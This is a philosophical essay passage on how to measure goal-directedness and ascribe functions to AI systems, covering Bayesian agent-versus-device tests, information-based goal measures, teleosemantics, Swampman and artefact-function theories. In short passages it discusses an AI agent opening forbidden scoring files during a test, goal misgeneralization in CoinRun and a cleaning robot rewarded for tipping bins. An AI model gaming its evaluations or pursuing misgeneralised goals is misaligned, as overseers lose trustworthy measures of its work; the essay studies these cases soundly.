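Comparing goals with each other does not show that the system has any, so Orseau and colleagues also consider descriptions that mention no goal. They call a system a *device* if the best description of it is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the best description is a goal that it optimises. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability, then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each given the behaviour.

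On their account, the thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. But its input-output rule is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. There can therefore be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a system that only reacts.

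They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks its next move from what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and takes the best step most of the time. Their published likelihoods imply these odds:

| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
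| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The wandering route gives stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there at all. Neither the device description nor the agent description predicts the random walk well, and it is classified as a device only because the agent description is worse.

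The wall-following result is less secure than its odds suggest. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but less so once someone states the simple rule. However, their list of possible goals contained only the four balloons, so they did not test wall avoidance as a goal. Their assumptions also determine how to classify a triangle that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. It is clearly an agent if agents may change goals along the way, but otherwise looks more like a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

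### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post, replaces the probability with the difference between two lengths: that of the shortest program that describes how the system responds to its history of inputs, and that of the simplest utility function (a rule that scores possible histories) for which that behaviour is optimal. The system's *telos* is how much shorter the utility function is than the program, give or take a constant.

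A reward of zero is a problem for this measure too, because it takes almost no bits to describe and makes any behaviour optimal. The post's solution is to add the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all the behaviours that are optimal for the utility function. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe how a machine makes paperclips in every kind of factory. A function that counts paperclips might take 200 bits, and picking out this machine's way of maximising them might take another 300, so the saving is about 9,500 bits. With a reward of zero, picking out the machine's behaviour takes nearly all 10,000 bits, so the saving is close to zero.

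A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because stating its goal, "give the right answer to each sum", takes about as many words as describing what it does. The post places humans in between, because much human behaviour comes from separate evolved habits that no short utility function covers.

A critic in the comments objected that a system that always goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A has no consistent preferences, and so no utility function. The reply was that a utility function can score whole histories instead of present states, and can give higher scores to histories in which B follows A. The reply is right, but such a function only restates the behaviour, so a system that fits no other kind has no telos in any useful sense.

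Mistakes are a bigger difficulty, because the behaviour has to be optimal for the utility function. A paperclip machine that regularly drops one clip in fifty would need a more complicated function under which dropping them is optimal. Nobody can compute the exact lengths either, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given behaviour. The measure is therefore better for thinking about examples than for testing a machine.

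### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, allow for mistakes from the start. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, works in four steps:

1. Choose a decision to study and a utility function that the system might be optimising.
2. For each level of success that a system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This represents a system that pursues the goal with that much skill and has no other tendencies.
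3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of blind guessing. What remains is the score.

Suppose that a cat can see food behind one of two doors and chooses that door 90% of the time. With only two options, the most random policy with a success rate of 90% is simply one that picks the food door with probability 0.9, and this is also the policy that predicts the cat best. MacDermott and colleagues measure accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability that a policy gave to what happened. In base 2, which gives an answer in bits, this is

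0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47.

Blind guessing gives each door a probability of 0.5, so it scores −1. The difference is about 0.53 bits. A cat that always found the food would score 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a cat that chose at random would score 0. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' own example, which goes towards cheese 80% of the time, scores about 0.28 bits.

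A cat that chose the food door only 10% of the time would also score 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that consistently missing the food is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can put a minus sign on scores for worse-than-chance performance. The score therefore shows that the food affects what the cat does, but the user has to say whether the cat is seeking or avoiding it.

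As one would want, doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As they made the agent choose the best move less often, its score fell towards zero.

In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues kept the agent's policy optimal but enlarged the target area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell again. Many policies achieve an easy goal, so success is weak evidence that the system was directed at it. But the agent headed for the nearest part of the target, and when the researchers used an algorithm to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because a narrower goal fitted the route better than the true one did.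 An observer who trusted the highest score would have ascribed a more specific goal than the one the policy was optimal for.

It is also hard to tell a system's final goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate events, it scores at least as high for those events as for the outcome. A cat that can get food only by going through a door scores at least as high for being on the other side of the door as for getting food. They see this as useful, since a tester can find signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the long term. But the theorem is also a formal version of Scheffler's problem that several goals can fit the same behaviour.

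The most serious limitation is that the score depends on the choice of variables. Every system whose actions are fully predictable gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it would not be very insightful to measure how far a language model is directed at the text it produces. The score can also be misleadingly low if a system is strongly directed at something that nobody thought to include among the variables.

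### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that difficulties like these will persist because nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement reveals only how well a system fits the formal model somebody has chosen for it.

One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it any cheese, so wandering at random is as good as searching, and they conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition is too permissive. It seems more accurate to call it too strict, because every behaviour in that grid scores zero, even a thorough search by a mouse that is plainly after cheese. This is the same problem as Scheffler's empty mousehole, and a tester can deal with it by putting the mouse in other grids, some with cheese.

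Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is stronger. For every goal there is a slightly more specific one, and they doubt that there is any general way to tell which one a system has. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter can offer the mouse a different cheese, or a biscuit, but she can't test every distinction she can put into words.

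Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, an observer has to model each mouse's expectations about the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This is a real problem for anyone who wants to measure groups of AI agents, but it isn't evidence that there is nothing to measure, as Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say.

Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, but the classifiers they then trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. They take this to show that many different arrangements of weights can realise the same goal. The experiment was limited to two artificial tasks and to classifiers that read the raw weights, and they acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain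 the failure. The weights determine what each network does with new examples, so a better method might well recover the task.

List is a realist about agency, and he answers the charge against Dennett by changing the role of the intentional stance. Dennett holds that being predictable from the stance is what makes something an intentional system, whereas List treats it as evidence that the thing is one. In the same way, a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive. Physicists believe in gravity because they can't explain the movements of bodies well without it, and nobody concludes that gravity is just an observer's interpretation. List thinks that if people can't explain a system's behaviour well without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, this is good evidence that the system really is an agent.

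List argues that descriptions at different levels don't compete, so goals can be indispensable even though every AI system also has a complete description at the level of its algorithm. For example, a person's neurons fire according to chemical laws, and she also votes for the party she prefers. List adds that a goal causes an action if the system would not have acted that way without the goal, and would have acted the same way with the goal in other similar circumstances. If altering a state inside a system systematically redirected its behaviour, engineers would have evidence for a goal that did not rest on prediction alone.

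The comparison with gravity works better for the claim that a system has goals than for the claim that it has a particular one. Physicists didn't have to choose between several theories of gravity that differed only in a minus sign. If the goal of clean floors and the goal of taking in dust explain a machine's behaviour equally well, the fact that goals are indispensable to the explanation supports the claim that the machine has one of the two, but doesn't show which.

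Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every measure depends on a model, but that doesn't make the result up to the observer. Anyone who asks how far the cat's choice of door is directed at food, using the same records and the same measure, will get 0.53 bits. People can disagree about which question to ask, and some goals may be so similar that there is no fact about which one an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions. For safety work, they would rather watch many agents interact in realistic simulations. But someone who sees a harmful pattern there will still want to know whether it would persist elsewhere, which is close to asking about a goal.

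### What an agent writes about its reasons

Investigators sometimes have to ascribe a goal without any of these measures. Suppose an AI agent taking a programming test opens files forbidden by the rules, including the code that scores its work. It may have wanted to copy the answers or to find out how the scorer worked.

The two motives could easily lead to the same actions, so a list of what the agent did might leave them about equally likely. Notes the agent wrote while it worked would be more useful, because an agent that wants the answers would probably write different things from one that wants to understand the scorer, even if both acted the same way. But notes are also behaviour, and the reasons an agent writes down may not match what produces its actions. Understanding the scorer may also be a means to a higher score, and MacDermott and colleagues' theorem explains why it can be hard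 to tell a means from a final goal.

### The vacuum cleaner

On Dennett's view, the vacuum cleaner's goal is dust intake, which the invented figures favour over clean floors by 16 to 1. Amusing the cat is not a serious candidate, because a machine with that goal would follow the cat from room to room. The frozen weights don't matter, because a system can be predictable without being able to learn. The machine may be close to the boundary between agent and device, though. If its whole policy amounts to "drive towards dust and push any full bin", that rule is about as short as the goal and predicts the machine's behaviour just as well.

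## Purpose from a history of selection

The rule "Drive towards dust and push any full bin" may predict everything the vacuum cleaner does, but we have to look at its training to explain why it follows that rule and not another. Many philosophers think a thing's purpose depends on this kind of explanation, so two things that are exactly alike today could have different purposes because they came about differently.

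Philosophers who define a thing's function by its history of selection, rather than by what it does now, have two reasons. A heart both pumps and thumps, so its current activity doesn't determine which of the two is its function. And a heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping.

### From Wright's formula to selected effects

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. By this formula, pumping is the heart's function, as it should be, but Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that the formula also counts effects that aren't functions. In his example, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a gas that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Releasing gas therefore meets Wright's definition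 of a function, even though the leak is just a fault in the hose.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a theory that excludes the leak. On their view, a function is a *selected effect*, the effect for which past selection kept or copied a trait. The leak has no ancestors, and it didn't displace rival leaks that released less gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Neander's 1991 definition for physiology, which amounts to three conditions on an item, such as a heart, whose function is to do Z:

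1. Earlier items of the same type did Z in the organism's ancestors.
2. Doing Z contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives.
3. This contribution caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces such items.

Only the pumping of ancestral hearts meets the second condition, so the thumping is an accident. The definition also allows for malfunction, which was a difficulty for Cummins, because it concerns what *earlier* hearts did. A diseased heart that can't pump still belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping.

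A trait can also lose a function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but we don't think a penguin's flippers are malfunctioning because it can't fly. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when they assign functions. This matters for machines trained in several rounds, because the latest round may have favoured different effects from the first.

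### Selection within one lifetime

Neander's definition requires genes and ancestors, which rules out anything an individual learns. Justin Garson's generalised theory drops this requirement. In a developing muscle, several nerve fibres often connect to the same muscle fibre and compete until only one connection is left. Garson counts this as selection even though the remaining connection has no offspring, so a part can get a function from whatever effect made it outlast the others.

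One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet resisting the waves isn't a function of their hardness. Garson answers that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. Nerve connections compete for the same muscle fibre, but a hard rock would last about as long without the soft ones.

Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory mainly concerns mental representation, combines history with the kind of evidence that behavioural tests provide. He requires an outcome to be *robust*, which means that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The outcome must usually also be *stabilised*: natural selection or learning favoured it, or it helped the system itself to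 survive. (Shea also accepts functions that come from a designer.)

When a system reliably reaches an outcome in varied conditions, and does so because past success shaped it, an observer has evidence for both lines 3 and 4 of the inference. A robust outcome on its own could be a fluke, and a trait with a long history of selection may do nothing that resembles steering, as with the colour of a moth's wings.

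### Whether gradient descent selects

Neural networks usually learn by *gradient descent*. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how a small change would affect the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. It then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss).

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the algorithm overwrites the weight with 0.48. It does not copy anything or eliminate a rival network with a weight of 0.52.

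*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) nevertheless treats training as a form of artificial selection, because weights that reduce errors are more likely to persist. According to the paper, the crucial difference from evolution is that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. This difference seems less important than the absence of copies. The theory requires only that a trait is there because of its effects, and a directed change can meet that requirement as well as a random one.

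The absence of copies does exclude gradient descent under Neander's definition. Under Garson's theory, the answer is less clear. Suppose that part of a network comes to detect heaps of dust. Later training will tend to preserve that detector while it improves performance and to overwrite it once it makes performance worse. Many engineers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a large weight lasts only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up. The parts of a network also compete to some extent. When one part already gives the right answer, the loss is low, and the other parts receive little pressure to develop the same ability. So it is reasonable to say that training selects among the parts of a single network, if not among networks.

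The vacuum cleaner's training fits the theory even better. Reinforcement learning resembles conditioning in animals, and Fred Dretske and David Papineau both accepted learning as a source of functions well before anyone applied the theory to language models.

Selection during training doesn't give everything in a network a function. Training starts from random weights, and some of what those weights do may survive because it never affected the loss. An engineer who finds an odd pattern in a finished network therefore can't assume that it has a function.

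### What language models are selected for

A language model first goes through *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. If pre-training counts as selection, one of the model's functions is to predict text. It is much less clear that any of the model's functions concern the world the text describes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some do. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from the ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. Their main evidence is *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a model after pre-training. In one common method, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt by norms such as truthfulness. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to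 give answers that the second model scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on how things are, so on this view the language model acquires the function of producing true statements and malfunctions when it produces a fluent falsehood.

The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about the thing, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A text-only model gets its information second-hand, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never encountered enriched uranium and can still think about it because others have told them about it.

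More tentatively, they suggest that pre-training alone can be enough in narrow domains. Researchers found that Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, has internal states that track the positions on the board and affect which moves it predicts. The effect on predictions is essential, because correspondences between a network and the world are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a correspondence may be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For instance, a model's states for "red" and "orange" might resemble each other only because the two words occur in similar sentences. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success.

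Two replies accept that training gives a model a selection history but deny that it is the right kind. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that the features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the theory became credible through its application to animals that have no language. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model's success depends on a person's judgement of its words. Cojocariu argues that the model's selection history is therefore connected to the world only through the raters.

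Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* supports part of the first reply with a much simpler system. A *word embedding* is a list of numbers that stands for a word. An Umeå University notice for an earlier talk on the work, also titled *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, names the algorithm as Word2Vec, from 2013. Mallory classifies embeddings as what Millikan calls *pushmi-pullyu* representations, which describe a situation and direct a response at once. A beaver's tail splash, for example, can mean both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive. On Mallory's analysis, the descriptive half of an embedding concerns the contexts in which a word appears, so the embedding for "cat" would be about the contexts of that word, not about cats. The analysis covers only one algorithm, though, and can't settle what fine-tuning adds to a large model.

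Cojocariu's charge of borrowing is not decisive. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs because a trainer rewards it, but its behaviour still concerns kerbs. The ICML paper raises a harder problem. Suppose that most raters falsely believe bats are blind and reward answers that agree. A model that calls bats blind is malfunctioning if its function is to say what is true, but working correctly if its function is to say what raters believe. Truth affected the rankings only through the raters' beliefs, so the training history supports the second reading at least as much as the first.

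The problem remains when software replaces the human raters. Software can reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests, but the model's function could then be to write programs that work or only programs that pass the tests. Even if a model had the function of producing true statements, that wouldn't show that it adjusts what it does to keep producing them when circumstances change.

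### What the frog's eye is for

Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed, using the example of a frog. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies, and flies feed it. All of these facts shaped the frog's visual system, so selection could have favoured that system for detecting flies, food or small dark moving things.

Jerry Fodor illustrated the difficulty with an idealised pond in which every fly is small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. If snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors, snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them just as much. The history of selection therefore can't determine which description gives the purpose of the snapping, even though the two differ on when a frog makes a mistake.

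Neander thinks the frog's signal represents a small, dark, moving thing. A frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. Catching something helped ancestral frogs only when it was food, so she takes the signal to mean food. Manolo Martínez thinks the signal represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious occur together, something like a fly.

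| What the signal means | Defender | Snapping at a lead pellet | Snapping at a small edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | Neander | Correct | Correct |
| Food | Millikan | Mistake | Correct |
| Fly | Martínez | Mistake | Mistake |

Others, including Dennett, accept that there may be no determinate answer for an animal as simple as a frog.

In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan argues that Neander wins this dispute but that her victory undermines the theory. Toads, which catch prey in much the same way, turn towards worm-like objects that move along their own length, and certain cells in the midbrain respond to just that pattern. Scientists can discover this by studying the cells, without knowing anything about the toad's ancestors. Egan also argues that mistakes don't require a history. A device that computes sums has made an error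 if it outputs 99 for 57 plus 43, however it came to exist.

That is right only if we already know that the device is an adder. The same outputs also fit the hypothesis that it correctly computes some odder function, in which case 99 is not an error. Egan relies on the scientist to identify a task at which the system succeeds, so the history of selection is still useful when the task itself is in doubt.

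Paul Pietroski's invented species, the *kimu*, shows how far an animal's goal can differ from the effect its behaviour was selected for. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. Those with the mutation enjoy seeing red, and climb a hill every morning to see it in the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection preserves the mutation solely for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state concerns the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it plainly concerns red. His answer is better for someone who wants to know the animal's goal, because a kimu that wanted to see red would go down into the valley if an experimenter put something red there, even with snorf nearby.

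### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues created a real case of this kind. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the agent earned its reward by touching a coin at the far right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The failure became much less common when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels.

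In the original training, collecting the coin and reaching the end always went together, like flies and small dark moving things in Fodor's pond, but the reward depended only on the coin. A follower of Millikan could therefore say that the agent's function is to get the coin, since only the coin explains why its earlier runs succeeded. On this view, an agent that runs past the coin is malfunctioning. A follower of Neander would ask what the agent had become sensitive to, and might answer that it was the end of the level. The second answer predicts the behaviour better, but it takes a test with a moved coin to show this, because the training record is the same either way.

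The experiment is now several years old, and its agents were tiny by current standards. In 2023 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported an agent that could cope with the moved coin without any new information about the reward, so the failure isn't inevitable even with the original training levels. In the same year, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent from the 2022 project that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they identified eleven channels in the network that track the cheese, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. They concluded that the agent pursued several goals, depending on the context, so it was wrong to assume that it had to be after only the cheese or only the corner.

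### Swampman and the copied model

If functions depend on a history of selection, a thing without that history has no functions. In 1987 Davidson imagined a freak accident that assembles a molecule-for-molecule replica of him out of a swamp. The replica, Swampman, walks into Davidson's house and talks philosophy with Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. On a strict selected-effects theory, Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping and his thoughts aren't about anything.

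Most people find this hard to believe. Neander replies that in nature only a process of selection produces anything as intricate as an eye, so we are used to inferring functions from the appearance of design, and this habit misleads us in such a far-fetched case. Millikan and Neander also compare functions with water. Before chemists discovered its composition, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but that didn't make it possible. Papineau says instead that the theory describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds Shea's looser theory more helpful. Shea's theory softens the result because Swampman's heart can begin to have a function once its pumping has kept him alive for a while.

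The strict theory gives the wrong answer about Swampman's goals from the moment he comes into existence. If someone blocks the path to Davidson's front door, Swampman will go round to the back. He passes every behavioural test for trying to reach the house, so a system can have a goal without a history of selection, even if none of its parts has a function.

The machine equivalent of Swampman is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained model's weights exactly. Such a file will never turn up in practice, but there are three common ways in which engineers produce models whose histories are less straightforward than an animal's.

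*Copying* is the simplest case. When a company installs the same weights on a million machines, the copies have had no training of their own. But each copy exists because the original did well in training, much as a heart exists because earlier hearts pumped, so the copies can inherit the original's functions. If the company trains ten models and installs only the best, copying also supplies the reproduction that gradient descent lacks.

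*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If a weight is 0.8 in a model fine-tuned on law and 0.2 in one fine-tuned on medicine, it becomes 0.5 in the merged model, a value that neither round of training produced. The merged model may still be good at both subjects. A strict theorist could say that its parts have no functions until somebody tests the model and keeps it for its results, or could trace its functions back to the parent models. This is harder than for a copy, because the merged model may have no part that corresponds to a part of either parent.

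*Distillation* trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The training rewards agreement with the teacher, so agreeing with the teacher is the student's most direct function. If the teacher is a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin when it has been moved, a student that does the same is doing what its own training shaped it to do, although it fails at the task the teacher was rewarded for.

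Millikan extends functions to cases like these. An octopus has mechanisms whose function is to produce camouflage, so a skin pattern that no octopus has worn before has the *derived* function of hiding this octopus, and a relational function of matching the rock beneath it. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, traces a longer chain in which evolution produced humans, humans shaped gradient descent, and gradient descent shaped the language model. A long enough chain will give almost any artefact a function, but each link also adds a candidate function. The student's function could be to match the teacher, to get the coin or to serve the developers, and the chain alone doesn't rank these candidates.

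### The vacuum cleaner

On the selected-effects theory, the vacuum cleaner's function is to take in dust, because training selected its policy for that effect and did not reward clean floors. Tipping over bins is also a function, since runs that included it scored higher. A machine that left full bins alone would therefore be malfunctioning, even though its owner would prefer it. Amusing the cat is an accidental effect because it had no influence on training. As with the frog, the history doesn't determine whether the machine's function is to take in dust or to reach whatever looks like dust to its camera. Nor does having a function show that the machine has a goal, though on Shea's version of the theory, the robustness of its dust collecting is some evidence that it does.

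## Purpose from makers, users or the system's own upkeep

On the selected-effects theory, a vacuum cleaner that tips over a full bin is working properly if that behaviour earned points in training. A customer who comes home to rubbish all over her kitchen will probably call it faulty anyway, because the company sold it to her for cleaning floors. Her complaint assumes that people's intentions determine what a machine is for.

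### What people intend

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, philosophers usually define an artefact as something that people intentionally make for a purpose by modifying material. The definition excludes wood shavings, which a carver produces unintentionally, and an unmodified stick thrown for a dog.

The simplest theory of what artefacts are for also relies on intentions. It holds that a thing has the function of doing F if and only if somebody designs, makes or uses it with the intention that it do F. Artiga states this theory in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* before rejecting it. The theory can account for the first zip, which is awkward for theories based on selection because it had no ancestors. Its inventor meant it to fasten two edges together, so on this theory it had that function from the start.

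However, the theory counts too many things as functions. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The designer's intention doesn't make the result a spacecraft. De Ridder also points out that a rock star in the right mood can rationally use a guitar to smash loudspeakers, though guitars aren't for that. The theory also excludes some functions. Artiga mentions totem poles, which can strengthen a tribe's sense of identity even if nobody in the tribe intends this. Anthropologists call this a latent function, but the theory doesn't count it as a function because nobody intends it.

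### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from how people use things. A *use plan* is a series of considered actions someone takes to achieve a goal, including actions on objects other than her own body. The plan for a bicycle pump, for example, is to fit it to the valve, work the handle until the tyre is firm, and remove the pump.

Their theory states when a person may justifiably ascribe a function to an object, relative to such a plan. Suppose that Ana has just bought a pump and thinks its function is to force air into tyres. She is justified if and only if she meets four conditions:

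1. She believes that the pump can force air into tyres.
2. She believes that the plan leads to a firm tyre partly because the pump can do this.
3. She can justify these beliefs by some account, such as basic physics or a demonstration in the shop.
4. Either she has told other people about the plan and her beliefs, or she received the plan from someone else, with testimony that its designer holds those beliefs.

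The third condition rules out flying as a function of the matchsticks, because the designer can't justify his belief that they will fly. The second condition rules out squeaking as a function of the pump, because no step of the plan depends on the squeak.

On this theory, a thing's function depends on the plan for using it. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day. Houkes and Vermaas call a use *proper* when it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, typically because recognised designers drew it up and passed it on.

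### A screwdriver, a zip and a printer

A painter who levers the lid off a tin with a screwdriver is using the tool for something it wasn't designed to do. If she teaches her apprentices to do the same, they can justifiably ascribe the function of opening tins to the screwdriver, relative to her plan. Its proper use is still to turn screws, but De Ridder allows that a new use can become standard if enough people adopt it.

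If the painter never tells anyone, she fails the fourth condition and can't ascribe the function, even while she is opening tins. This seems acceptable for a brief improvisation, but wrong for a castaway who builds a fish trap and lives on her catch for years without meeting anyone, because the trap is plainly for catching fish. Perhaps being able to explain her plan to somebody should be enough.

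A prototype that has never worked raises a different problem for Houkes and Vermaas's theory. Artiga imagines Gideon Sundback, the zip's inventor, holding an early version and thinking that its function is to join two edges, but that it doesn't work yet. Sundback doesn't believe that this object can join edges, so he fails the first condition and, under the theory, can't ascribe the function he is trying to achieve. If careful tests had misled him into thinking it worked, he could have ascribed the function, because a justified belief can be false.

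On Artiga's own theory, function comes in degrees. An effect is a paradigm case of function if people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had the effect, and if someone in control of this particular thing designs, makes or intends to use it for that effect. The failed zip prototype meets only the second condition, so joining edges is a marginal function of it. This is fairly plausible, since the prototype does seem to be *for* something in a weaker sense than the zip on a pair of trousers is.

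When a maker and a user disagree about what an object is for, Houkes and Vermaas can say that it has one function relative to the maker's plan and another relative to the user's, and that the maker's is usually the proper one. Hurshman (2023) argues in *Artifacts and intervention* that an artefact's function consists of the effects that help its kind to persist, so it doesn't rest on either party's intentions.

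Suppose a printer rejects cheap ink cartridges, and the company keeps making that model because expensive cartridges bring in so much money. Rejecting cheap ink would then be one of the printer's functions, even if every buyer hates it and no advertisement mentions it. Hurshman wants ascriptions of function to guide how people intervene when technology has effects they don't want. Knowing that the printer has this function would help a buyer see that changing brands makes more sense than sending it for repair.

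### Parts that nobody designed

An engineer who designs a pump can usually explain why she included each part, but an engineer who trains a neural network can't do this for its weights. Hurshman's 2024 paper "Do opaque algorithms have functions?" argued that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how they work. Under Ana's conditions for the pump, someone who has never examined a particular group of weights can't justifiably say that its function is to detect full dustbins, because she can't believe that it does so.

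This summary of Hurshman's argument comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference. The abstract offers a reply in two steps. First, an AI system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it to predict text. Second, a component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component.

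The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but according to the abstract, forming these plates was still the minerals' function, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

A good answer to Hurshman is that wanting the whole to do something can be enough to give its parts functions. People chewed willow bark for pain long before chemists isolated its active ingredient, and it would be strange to deny that the ingredient had a function merely because nobody had heard of it.

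It is less clear that the reply accounts for malfunction, which the abstract presents as an advantage over Cummins's causal-role functions. A group of weights might register the word "not" and so help a chatbot answer questions correctly. If the group misses a "not" in one long sentence, we can call this a malfunction, because the group normally contributes. But if further training damages the group so badly that it never registers "not" again, Millikan's objection to Cummins applies here too, because a group that no longer contributes has no function to fail at. We could repair the definition by referring to what the group used to do, but the abstract's functions are meant to be independent of the training history. We could compare one batch of concrete with others, but there may be nothing to compare with a network that engineers trained only once.

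The first step also makes functions very easy to acquire. A fraudster who uses the chatbot to write scam emails gives it the deployment function of writing them, and any component that makes it refuse would then fail to contribute to that function. Houkes and Vermaas's distinction between proper and alternative use would help with this case. But on the abstract's account, functions determine what a network's internal states represent. If two people run identical copies of a network for different purposes, the same state might represent different things in the two copies. That is harder to accept than the idea that an aspirin tablet is a painkiller for one person and a blood thinner for another.

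The abstract also argues that deployment functions fit the aims of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks to predict failures and build models that serve people better. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes a compatible view, that assessing whether a network fulfils its function requires breaking it down into components and working out what each contributes. This will often be right, but suppose some of the vacuum cleaner's weights detect full dustbins. They contribute nothing to clean floors, so they have no deployment function, but they are the weights an engineer most needs to find to learn why the machine tips bins over. Deployment functions help identify what has gone wrong, but explaining it may require looking at causal roles and training.

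### Human goals as part of artificial agency

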